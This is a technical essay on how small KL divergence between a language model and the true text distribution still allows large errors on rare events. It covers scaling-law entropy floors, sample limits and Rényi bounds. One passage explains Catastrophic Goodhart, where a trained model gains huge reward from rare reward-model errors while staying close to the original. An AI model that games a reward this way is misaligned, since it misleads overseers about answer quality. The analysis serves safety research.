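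Combining several models can produce such a competitor. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) pooled the predictions of models that in some cases differed only in their random training seed. The pooled prediction has a lower loss than the average of its members, and the difference is a lower bound on the members' average divergence. The rest of that divergence includes every error the members share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this part invisible because it cannot be detected from disagreement among the members. If an event is missing from every member's training data, the resulting error is likely to be invisible in this sense.

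Good calibration also does not show that a model is close to the true distribution. A model is fully calibrated if, among all the contexts in which it makes a given prediction, the next tokens occur at the predicted rates. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to improve 45 public models by adjusting their predictions without using the context, and one simple adjustment lowered the loss by less than 0.34 per cent in every case. The models were therefore close to calibrated, as far as that adjustment could detect. But a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequencies of tokens is also fully calibrated, even though it diverges enormously from real text.

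Mismatches with the true distribution P appear when models continue their own writing. If a model's distribution Q equalled P, the entropy of its texts would equal its loss on human texts, and researchers can measure both. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that the entropy per step rises as the generated text grows longer, while the text's quality falls. Among models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones accumulated this error at about the same rate as smaller ones. The mismatch proves that the models differ from P over whole texts. This comparison could not prove that Q equals P, however, because different distributions can have the same entropy.

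### Irreducible loss in scaling laws

Most attempts to separate entropy from divergence rely on extrapolation. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D, with constants fitted to many training runs. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula has no constant term, so its predicted loss approaches zero as N and D grow without limit. Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* added a constant for each kind of data, called the irreducible loss. It interpreted this constant as an estimate of the entropy and the rest of the loss as an approximation to the KL divergence, "under plausible assumptions" about what happens with infinite data and compute.

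In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the form that is now standard:

loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, which recent theory still identifies with entropy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates it with the conditional entropy of the output given the input, the lowest loss any predictor can reach. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes how the loss approaches the entropy of each token given the preceding ones, up to the longest context the model can use. Both papers concern the true irreducible loss, which a fitted E equals only if the fit is accurate and the formula holds far beyond the largest model trained so far.

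The fit can go wrong. Epoch AI's study *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. A new fit to these results gave an E of 1.8172 nats per token, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 1.6934 in the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their optimiser had stopped too early.

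The correction of 0.12 nats to E has little effect on the predicted loss but a much larger effect on the estimated divergence, which is the loss minus E. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original formula gives a loss of 1.92 nats per token and the corrected one 1.97. The estimated divergence falls from 0.23 nats per token to 0.16, or from about 230 nats to 160 over a text of 1,000 tokens. Both estimates are far above the 0.01 nats per token used in the earlier example.

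Even a perfectly executed fit leaves E uncertain, because a high floor with a fast approach looks much like a low floor with a slow one. Let x stand for model size in some unit, and compare two curves:

1.7 + x^(−0.3) and 1.8 + 0.904 · x^(−0.351)

The two curves differ by less than 0.005 nats between x = 1 and x = 10, although their floors are 0.1 nats apart. Measuring more sizes and a wider range helps to distinguish them, but how much depends on the noise in the measured losses.

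Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied this problem on published sets of training runs. For each of four sets, they took the fit that the usual procedure returned and searched for others that matched the data at least as well. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget. The predicted compute needed for a given loss differed between the extreme fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of that range came from poor optimisation, so they also developed a search guaranteed to come within a chosen tolerance of the best fit. On synthetic data, two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. The search can also give the range of predictions from all near-optimal fits, but only if the formula is assumed to be correct.

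The estimated floor also depends on which formula is fitted. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained 117 models on program code and fitted two formulas to their losses. The standard formula gave an irreducible loss of 0.2193, and a more flexible one called Farseer gave 0.0000008. Farseer fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82 per cent against 1.03, and was also more accurate on three models trained with more compute and left out of the fit. The best of those three had a loss of 0.2538. Subtracting each floor from that loss gives an estimated divergence of about 0.035 by the standard formula and 0.254 by Farseer, which is about seven times as large.

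Luo and colleagues give a reason to think the floor on cross-entropy is near zero. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, almost every passage of 4,095 tokens occurs only once, so the corpus contains a single next token for it and leaves no uncertainty. This is true of the corpus, but it does not show that P has zero entropy. A programmer who had written the same 4,095 tokens might have continued differently, and a model that had memorised the corpus would still have a cross-entropy above zero on new code.

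A fit can also produce a nonzero constant when the lowest possible error is known to be zero. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs the internal activations of a larger one, and a big enough autoencoder can do so perfectly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) nevertheless reports that adding an irreducible term made the curves fit much better. Its tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the unstructured ones improves very slowly with autoencoder size. The exponent relating error to size was −0.04 on pure noise, compared with about −0.26 on activations from a small language model. With an exponent of −0.04, halving the error requires an autoencoder about 34 million times as large, so the error looks constant over any practical range. If a language model's errors in unusual contexts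 shrink that slowly, they would be included in the fitted estimate of entropy.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assume a value for the entropy floor and vary it. For recent web text they use 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. At about 4.7 bytes per token, the width of that range amounts to about 345 nats over 1,000 tokens. The loss of the public model Qwen2.5-32B is about 0.42 nats per byte on this kind of text, so its divergence from the true distribution would be between roughly 0.08 and 0.16 nats per byte, depending on the floor.

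### What samples can prove about entropy

A more basic weakness of extrapolation is that it can give a floor far above the true entropy. Suppose a computer generates a trillion digits from a secret 64-bit number, using a method that no existing model can detect. The secret number determines every digit, so the whole sequence has an entropy of at most about 44 nats. Every existing model would still have a loss of about 2.3 nats per digit, the same as on truly random digits, and a scaling law fitted to those losses would show a floor at 2.3.

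McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a general limit of this kind. They consider rules that take n independent samples and return a lower bound on the entropy. The rule must be valid for every possible distribution, meaning that the number it returns is at most the true entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. It may use the pattern of repetitions in the sample, that is, how many items occur once, how many twice and so on, which they say contains all the information relevant to estimating the entropy. Their theorem states that for n ≥ 50 and any k ≥ 2, whatever the true distribution,

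lower bound ≤ ln(2kn²)

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. The right-hand side equals 2 ln n + ln 2k, so doubling the sample raises it by only 1.4 nats. For a trillion samples, ln n is about 28 nats, and with k = 100 the limit is about 61 nats. If text really has an entropy near Hoffmann and colleagues' 1.69 nats per token, a passage of 36 tokens already reaches that limit, and a text of 1,000 tokens has about 1,700 nats.

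The proof constructs a second distribution that has low entropy but produces the same kind of sample. It keeps the kn² most likely items of the original distribution unchanged and replaces all the others with kn² new items that share the remaining probability equally. The second distribution has at most 2kn² items, so its entropy is at most ln(2kn²). Under both distributions, every item outside the unchanged group has a probability of at most 1/(kn²). By the calculation behind the birthday paradox, the chance that any of these items turns up twice in n draws is about 0.5/k. When none does, the two distributions produce every pattern of repetitions with the same probability. A rule that returned more than ln(2kn²) for samples from the original would therefore do the same for samples from the second distribution, where that answer would be false.

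For example, a trillion texts with no repeats could come from a source with unlimited variety or from a fixed list of 10²⁶ equally likely texts, whose entropy is 60 nats. A trillion draws from that list would contain no repeat 99.5 per cent of the time.

The theorem limits what anyone can prove about a model's divergence from P. A guaranteed upper bound on the divergence is the loss minus a guaranteed lower bound on the entropy. If the loss on texts of 1,000 tokens is 1,920 nats, subtracting the entropy bound of 61 leaves 1,859, which makes the Bretagnolle–Huber bound indistinguishable from 1. If the true entropy were 1,700 nats, a perfect model's loss would also be 1,700, and nobody could use samples alone to certify a divergence below about 1,640, even though the actual divergence would be zero.

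McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit for the reverse divergence, KL(Q||P), which grows when a model produces things that rarely occur in reality. Even with complete knowledge of Q, no lower bound that is computed from n samples of P and valid for all distributions can reliably exceed ln n, which is about 28 nats for a trillion samples. The proof uses a distribution that can be mistaken for P, made by mixing a proportion 1/n of Q into P. The reverse divergence from this mixture is at most ln n, and n draws from it have at least a one in four chance of including none from Q.

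Some assumptions about the distribution make it possible to estimate its entropy. If someone knows that a text consists of independent draws from the three-outcome example, a few thousand draws are enough to estimate the entropy per draw at about 0.33 nats. The entropy of a text of 1,000 draws is 1,000 times that, or about 331 nats. The independence assumption rules out the impostor, which does not consist of independent draws. Another common assumption is that the number of possible items is smaller than the sample, but then the entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the sample size, and the assumption is false for texts and images. Researchers can also avoid the problem by using artificial languages, for which they choose P themselves. For human language, assuming that a power law continues for ever would determine the entropy, but nobody has an independent way to check that assumption.

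The theorem also allows estimates that are good but not guaranteed. McAllester and Stratos tested this on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. They generated pairs of correlated 128-dimensional variables whose true mutual information was 106.3 nats, and gave each method 128 samples per training step. Methods based on lower bounds returned between 5 and 62 nats, while subtracting one fitted cross-entropy from another gave 104.2. The subtraction method was just as accurate when the fitted models had a slightly wrong shape. In this test a model family close to the truth was available, and the simple structure of the data made learning easy. We don't know whether language models come as close to the entropy of text.

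McAllester and Stratos point out that a guaranteed lower bound on the entropy of text would show that no future system could predict text better than that bound. They therefore describe such bounds as "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence" and find it unsurprising that the bounds are out of reach.

### Errors in the measured loss

The cross-entropy is easier to measure than the entropy, but a test set gives only an estimate of it. McAllester and Stratos state the standard margin of error. If the model's surprise never exceeds some maximum F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over n independent test items is within

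F · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true cross-entropy. Suppose the model's lowest probability for any outcome is one in a billion, so that F is 20.7 nats. With a million test items, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is 0.028 nats. That is accurate enough to compare most models. It is far too coarse to detect that an outcome with a true probability of one in a million has been given one in a billion, which raises the loss by 0.000006 nats. Reducing the margin to that size would take about 23 trillion items.

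The formula describes the worst case, and comparing two models on the same items cancels much of the noise. But the comparison can reveal the fault only if the test set contains the rare outcome. Ninety per cent of test sets of 100,000 items would not include it, and on those the faulty model would score very slightly better than the true distribution. If the model gives some outcome a probability of zero, F is infinite and the formula gives no margin.

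Test data may also have leaked into the training data. If a model has memorised 5 per cent of the test text so well that its loss there is close to zero, its average loss falls from 1.92 to 1.82 nats per token. That change is almost as large as the difference between the two estimates of E from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. With enough leakage, the measured loss can even fall below the entropy, which on fresh data can happen only by chance.

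Researchers guard against leakage by testing on text that cannot have been in the model's training data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used web pages collected in August 2026. Luo and colleagues used 6.3 million tokens of a company's private code and searched the training data for exact and near copies. Each of these precautions also changes the distribution against which the model is measured. Private code by experienced engineers differs from the public repositories used for training, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that no single source represents all code.

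The same problem arises when people use a model on material that differs from the test set. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds disagreed more on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs than on ordinary web text. Since these models shared their training data and design, greater disagreement on such material means a higher minimum for their average divergence from the true distribution.

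A change in the mix of contexts can turn a negligible error into a large one. In the context that occurs in one text in a million, a divergence of 5 nats adds only 0.000005 nats to the total, and Pinsker's bound for this contribution alone is 0.0016. If users looking for weaknesses after release bring up the same context in one conversation in a hundred, it adds 0.05 nats and the bound rises to 0.16, although the model's loss on the original test set has not changed.

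## How wrong can a rare event's probability be when the divergence is small?

Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound on the error in every event's probability, whether the event is common or rare. A sharper bound also uses Q(A), the probability the model gives to an event A. If KL(P||Q) is at most ε nats, then ε and Q(A) determine the largest possible value of the true probability, P(A). If the divergence is 0.01 nats and the model gives an event a probability of one in a billion, its true probability could be as high as one in 1,260.

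### The exact limit for one event

Write p for P(A) and q for Q(A). The proof of Pinsker's inequality merged all outcomes into two, A and not-A, whose divergence is

kl(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Merging never increases the divergence, so kl(p, q) ≤ KL(P||Q) ≤ ε.

Multiplying the model's probability for every outcome in A by p/q, and for every other outcome by (1 − p)/(1 − q), gives a true distribution that reaches this limit. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is then constant within A and constant outside it, so the divergence is exactly kl(p, q). Since kl(p, q) increases as p rises above q, the largest possible P(A) is the p above q at which kl(p, q) = ε. If ln(1/q) is no greater than ε, A could be certain.

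The table gives the largest possible P(A).

| Q(A) | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0082 | 0.037 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.76 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00079 | 0.0068 | 0.059 | 0.52 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.00052 | 0.0047 | 0.043 | 0.39 |

At ε = 0.01, an event with a model probability of 10⁻⁹ could have a true probability about 800,000 times as high. In that worst case, the relative difference between P and Q is less than 0.1 per cent on every outcome outside A.

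The column for ε = 10 applies to a text of 1,000 tokens when the divergence is 0.01 nats per token. An event could then occur in more than half of real texts even if the model assigns it a probability of one in a billion. The corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs implied a much larger divergence, about 160 nats over 1,000 tokens. At that level, any event with a model probability above 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ could be certain to occur in real texts.

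These are worst cases that a real model is unlikely to reach, because P must differ from Q only in the total weight of A, and a real model's errors are probably spread over many events. Many rare events also cannot reach the limit together. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a billion to each of 1,000 mutually exclusive disasters. Their combined probability under the model is 10⁻⁶, so at ε = 0.01 their combined true probability is at most 0.0016. The true probabilities are therefore, on average, at most about 1,600 times the model's. For a million such disasters, the average factor is at most about 8.

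In the three-outcome example, the model that gives the rare outcome a tenth of its true probability underestimates it by almost as much as its divergence allows. The true probability is 0.001, and with this model's divergence of 0.0014 nats, it could be at most 0.001002.

### Worst-case tails

The limit falls very slowly as the model's probability falls. Going down the first column of the table, Q(A) shrinks by a factor of a billion and the largest possible P(A) by a factor of only 16. To see why, write h(p) for the entropy of a two-outcome distribution with probabilities p and 1 − p. The two-outcome divergence is at least p · ln(1/q) − h(p), which gives

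P(A) ≤ [ε + h(p)] / ln(1/Q(A))

As Q(A) approaches zero with ε fixed, the largest possible p also approaches zero, and so does h(p). The limit therefore approaches

ε / ln(1/Q(A))

Squaring a very small model probability, for example from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰, only about halves the limit. The simple formula is accurate only when Q(A) is extremely small. At ε = 0.01, it gives 0.00048 for Q(A) = 10⁻⁹, where the exact limit is 0.00079. For Q(A) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it is within 5 per cent of the exact limit.

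Statisticians face the same problem in extreme value theory, which estimates the chance of events more extreme than any in the data. In *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) give the example of engineers who have 200 years of wind speeds for New York and must design a skyscraper for a wind that occurs once in 1,000 years. The engineers fit a distribution and extrapolate, but the fitted distribution may be wrong where there are no data. Blanchet and Murthy consider every distribution within a chosen divergence of the fitted one and calculate the highest probability that any of them gives to exceeding a level x. The fitted distribution corresponds to Q and the unknown true distribution to P, so the divergence is in the same direction as in cross-entropy.

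If the fitted probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−β), a common pattern for insurance losses, ln(1/Q(A)) is about β · ln x. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, accordingly find that the worst-case probability under a KL limit falls like

ε / (β · ln x)

With β = 3 and ε = 0.01, the model's probability falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁸ as x grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, while the worst case falls only from 0.00079 to 0.00031. If the fitted tail falls exponentially, like e^(−x), the worst case falls like ε/x.

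The worst case at each level x comes from a different distribution, but Blanchet and Murthy show that a single distribution can have a heavy tail at every level. However small the permitted divergence is, it allows a distribution whose tail is at least a constant divided by the square of ln(1/Q(A)). For an exponential model, such a tail falls no faster than 1/x², which makes the variance infinite. For a model with a power-law tail, even the mean is infinite. Blanchet and Murthy call worst-case analyses with infinite answers "neither useful nor interesting" and recommend other divergences.

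Choosing another distance requires care. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Moving a probability of ε/x from a point near zero to x changes this distance by only about ε. Birghila and colleagues show that, under the simplest form of the distance, the worst-case probability of exceeding x falls like ε/x, however quickly the tail of the fitted model falls.

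### The effect of a rare error on the loss

The same equation gives the smallest increase in loss that an error on a rare event can cause. Suppose the true probability is a small number p, and the model gives A only p/k, with everything else in proportion. The loss is then higher than the minimum by approximately

p · (ln k − 1 + 1/k)

For an event with true probability p = 10⁻⁶, lowering the model's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² raises the resulting divergence only from 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 12.8 × 10⁻⁶ nats. With a total divergence of 0.01 nats, a model could assign a probability of one in a billion to each of about 1,700 separate events whose true probability is one in a million.

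With a divergence of 0.01 nats, the model could give a one-in-a-million event a probability as low as about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹. It can't underestimate more common events as severely. The model must give an event at least about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ if its true probability is 0.001, and at least 0.06 if its true probability is 0.1.

Minimising cross-entropy penalises overestimating a rare event's probability more than underestimating it by the same factor, although both penalties are small. If the true probability is one in a million and the model gives one in 1,000, the loss rises by about 0.001 nats, which is 168 times the increase if the model gives one in a billion. The overestimate takes probability away from the outcomes that usually occur, so the loss on each of them is slightly higher.

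### Events that never happen

A model can also give probability to something that never happens at all. If P(A) = 0, the two-outcome divergence is −ln(1 − q), so

Q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

This limit is about 1 per cent for ε = 0.01 and 99.995 per cent for ε = 10. In Aboulalaâ's example, a language model puts 3 per cent of its probability on implausible tokens at each position. The model reaches the limit exactly if real texts never contain those tokens and its probabilities for all other tokens are proportional to the true ones. Its divergence is then −ln 0.97 = 0.0305 nats per token, or 15.2 nats over 500 tokens. The chance that a generated text of that length contains an implausible token is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰⁰, which equals 1 − e^(−15.2).

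This is the error to worry about when a model imitates people and some action would be a disaster that no person would cause. A small reverse divergence, KL(Q||P), gives better protection, and the table above applies to it with P and Q exchanged. If the reverse divergence is 0.01 nats and people do something once in a billion times, the model does it at most once in 1,260 times. If people never do it, the model never does either, because otherwise the reverse divergence would be infinite.

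*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a guarantee of this kind for a program that learns by imitating a demonstrator, such as a human worker. The program starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it watches the demonstrator act. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives it. Suppose there are two leading candidates, one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two actions and the other with 0.6 and 0.4. The program takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

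As long as the true demonstrator is among the leading candidates, the program never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. When the demonstrator's own choices are included, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator, where θ is the chance that the program asks the demonstrator to choose. Cohen and colleagues show that θ falls towards zero over time. They also derive an upper bound on KL(Q||P), where Q is the program and P is the demonstrator, and prove that an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the program.

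In a simulation that illustrates the method, a travel agent program uses about half a million candidate models to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left.

The theorem's numerical limit is far weaker than this result. A parameter α determines how many leading candidates the program considers, and the limit grows with 1/α³. Suppose there are two possible actions, the true demonstrator has a prior weight of one half, and α is 0.05. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is above 1 for any event with a probability above about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁴ under the demonstrator. The theorem also excludes cases in which the true demonstrator drops out of the leading candidates, which can have a probability of up to 10 per cent in this example. A smaller α makes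 such cases rarer but weakens the limit.

The proof also assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list, that α is smaller than the demonstrator's prior weight, that the program can always ask for help, and that the environment responds the same way to the program as to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is unrealistic in many settings. A language model trained on a fixed dataset has no demonstrator to ask, so the theorem does not apply to it.

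### Expected harm

A disaster's expected harm matters more to a planner than its probability, because expected harm also reflects severity. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people and the model gives it a probability of one in a billion. The expected harm under the model is 0.001 deaths, but with a divergence of 0.01 nats, the true expected harm could be almost 800 deaths.

For harm of varying size, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives a limit. Let h(x) be the harm from outcome x, and write E_P and E_Q for averages over draws from P and Q. For every λ > 0,

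E_P[h] ≤ (1/λ) · ( ln E_Q[e^(λh)] + KL(P||Q) )

The proof compares P with a third distribution, R(x) = Q(x) · e^(λh(x))/Z, where Z = E_Q[e^(λh)] makes the probabilities add up to 1. Expanding the logarithm gives

KL(P||R) = KL(P||Q) − λ · E_P[h] + ln Z

The left-hand side is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality. If h is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, the best choice of λ gives exactly the two-outcome limit on P(A).

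The inequality is useful when large harms are unlikely enough under the model. If the harm has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 under Q and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the true mean is at most 1.15. But if the tail is heavy, meaning it falls more slowly than any exponential, E_Q[e^(λh)] is infinite for every positive λ and the inequality puts no upper limit on the true mean.

No other argument could give a limit in that case. Suppose the model's probability of a harm greater than t is t^(−3) for every t ≥ 1, so its expected harm is 1.5. We can construct a true distribution by choosing a threshold t, raising the probability of a harm above it to 100/t, and lowering the probabilities of all other harms in proportion.

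| Threshold t | True probability of harm above t | Divergence in nats | True expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 0.22 | 151.5 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 151.5 |
| 10⁹ | 0.0000001 | 0.0000045 | 151.5 |

The expected harm is about 100 times the model's figure in every row, even as the divergence approaches zero. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the expected harm arbitrarily large.

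*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this construction to study the penalty on KL(Q||Q₀) in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where Q is the trained model and Q₀ the earlier one. The trained model comes first in this divergence but second in the KL(P||Q) of cross-entropy training. In the construction, the trained model therefore replaces P, Q₀ replaces Q, and the reward replaces harm.

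The reward function only estimates how good an answer is, and the KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from errors in that estimate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under Q₀, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from Q₀. Such a model behaves almost exactly like Q₀ but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. If these rewards come from errors in the reward function, the model's answers may be no better on average than Q₀'s.

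Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some from a chatbot, and the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A chatbot that gave the best of these 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the original by about 13 nats, and its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so heavier tails may exist.

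The theorem also does not show that training would find the harmful models. They are one family among many with high rewards, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training. Capping the reward rules out the problem. Capping harm also restores a finite limit on expected harm, but that limit does not apply to disasters worse than the cap.

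### What a stronger divergence would guarantee

KL divergence gives weak limits because it depends on the ratio P/Q only through its logarithm. Rényi divergences give large ratios more weight. For an order α greater than 1,

D_α(P||Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, and it never decreases as α increases. Merging outcomes does not increase it either, so with D for the divergence and only the outcomes A and not-A,

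p^α · q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α · (1 − q)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D)

Leaving out the second term, which is positive, and solving for p gives a simple limit:

P(A) ≤ (e^D · Q(A))^((α−1)/α)

For α = 2, D = 0.01 and Q(A) = 10⁻⁹, this limit is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Keeping the second term gives the exact limit, which is a tenth of that. The table compares the two limits at several orders for the same D and Q(A).

| Order α | Simple limit on P(A) | Exact limit on P(A) |
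|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 1 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ∞ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ |

At infinite order, D is the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), so an event's true probability is at most e^D times the probability the model assigns to it.

Limiting the order-2 Rényi divergence to 0.01 nats is much stricter than limiting the KL divergence to 0.01 nats. In the worst case for KL, an event with a model probability of 10⁻⁹ has a true probability of 0.00079, and the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 6.4 nats. The Rényi limit is also tighter for longer texts. If a text has 1,000 independent tokens, each with an order-2 divergence of 0.01 nats, the total is 10 nats, and P(A) is at most 0.0047 for Q(A) = 10⁻⁹. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token instead, the limit is 0.52.

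Blanchet and Murthy show that when the Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is bounded, a power-law tail falling like x^(−β) becomes, at worst, a heavier power law falling roughly like x^(−β(α−1)/α). At order 2, a tail of x^(−4) becomes at worst x^(−2). An exponential tail stays lighter than any power law, even in the worst case.

Birghila and colleagues applied a closely related divergence, the Hellinger divergence, to 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990. At order 2.86, the worst-case tail was only slightly more pessimistic than the ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval. They chose the order so that the worst-case rate of decline would match the edge of such an interval, so the agreement does not show that the limit would hold for future fires.

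The upper limits from all orders hold at once, so Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, choose the order that gives the lowest one for each level of rarity. They find that no order gives an informative upper limit if KL(P||Q) is greater than ln(1/Q(A)), which is 20.7 nats when Q(A) is one in a billion. The same argument with P and Q exchanged gives a lower limit on P(A). At order 2, this limit is Q(A)² · e^(−D), where D is now the divergence of Q from P. For Q(A) = 10⁻⁹ and a small D, it is only about 10⁻¹⁸, but it rules out a true probability of zero.

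Dupuis and colleagues mainly use these limits to measure how strongly a rare event's probability responds to small changes in a model's parameters. A classical limit based on the Cramér–Rao inequality grows like 1/√Q(A), which makes it useless for rare events. For example, a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1 has about a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding its mean by more than 6. If that threshold stays fixed while the mean shifts, the chance changes at a relative rate of 6.2. Their limit on this rate is 6.4, and the classical one is about 32,000. The method needs only the model, not the true distribution, so an engineer can use it to find which parameters need accurate estimates. It cannot detect an error that no change of parameters would correct.

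Using a Rényi divergence as a guarantee about the truth requires knowing its value, which is harder to estimate than the KL divergence. When researchers compare two models by KL divergence, the unknown entropy of the real data cancels. The order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average of P(x)/Q(x) over real data. This average does not separate into a part for P and a part for Q, so nothing cancels, and samples and model probabilities alone are not enough to calculate the divergence or even to compare two models directly.

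Very large ratios can also dominate the average. In the KL worst case where the order-2 divergence is 6.4 nats, the event A contributes 99.8 per cent of the average, although it happens only once in 1,260 draws. A would be missing from 45 per cent of samples of 1,000 draws, and those samples would give an estimated divergence of almost exactly zero, even if a researcher knew P(x) for every outcome in them. With heavy enough tails, the true divergence can be infinite while every sample gives a finite estimate.

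McAllester and Stratos's result on what can be proved from samples also applies to Rényi divergences. For any order above 1, they are at least as large as the KL divergence, so a guaranteed upper bound on one would also bound the KL divergence.

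## What can a finite training set teach about events it hardly contains?

A model with a small divergence from the true distribution can still make large errors on rare events, and training can correct such an error only if the data contain some information about the event. Suppose an event A has true probability p and the training set has n independent examples. The chance that none of them contains A is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). If p is one in a million, a training set of a million examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing no case of A.

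A model that predicts only whether an event A happens has one parameter, Q(A), and maximum likelihood sets it to A's observed frequency. If A is possible but never occurs in the data, Q(A) is zero and KL(P||Q) is infinite. A training set of any size can lack A, so the expected divergence is always infinite, as Chen and colleagues point out. A network with a softmax output cannot assign A a probability of exactly zero, but training on data without A only lowers the probability it assigns to A.

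If an event A has probability p in each independent example, a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in n examples requires (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05. So n must be at least about ln 20 / p, or 3/p, which is three million examples for a one-in-a-million event. The same calculation gives the "rule of three" in statistics: if A does not occur in n examples, p is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The rule gives no lower limit, so a million examples without A are compatible with a probability of one in 400,000, one in a billion or zero.

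A single occurrence of A gives only a rough estimate of p. If A occurs once in a million examples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from about one in 40 million to one in 180,000. Estimating p with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value takes about 100 occurrences, or about 100/p examples.

Add-one smoothing, which goes back to Laplace, avoids the zero by adding one imaginary case of A and one of not-A. If A occurs k times in n examples, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After a million examples without A, this gives about one in a million, and the divergence is finite. But if the true probability is one in a billion, the estimate is a thousand times too high. The formula gives the correct average of p given the data if every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, which is an implausible assumption for a disaster.

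With many possible outcomes, the assumption matters far more. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a context occurs ten times in the training data, always followed by the same token. Add-one smoothing gives that token a probability of 11/50,010, or 0.02 per cent, and spreads the rest over tokens that never followed the context. Adding a thousandth to each count instead of one still gives the unseen tokens 83 per cent of the probability. The ten examples cannot determine the right amount to add.

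### Missing mass

The missing mass is the total probability of all outcomes that do not appear in a sample. If we use the observed frequencies as probability estimates, its estimated value is zero. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is instead the share of the sample made up of outcomes that occur exactly once. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

Suppose an engineer's log lists 20 pump faults: nine leaking seals, six worn bearings, two broken sensors, one burnt-out motor, one cracked housing and one blocked inlet. Three kinds of fault appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is 3/20, or 15 per cent.

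To see why this works, remove one entry from the log and ask whether its kind appears among the other 19. It does not if the entry is one of the three single faults. Going through all the entries in turn gives three new kinds in 20 trials. On average, the estimate therefore equals the missing mass of a sample with one entry fewer:

Σ P(x) · (1 − P(x))^(n−1)

The engineer learns from the estimate that new kinds of fault together account for about 15 per cent of future faults, but not how many kinds there are, what they are, or whether one of them could destroy the plant.

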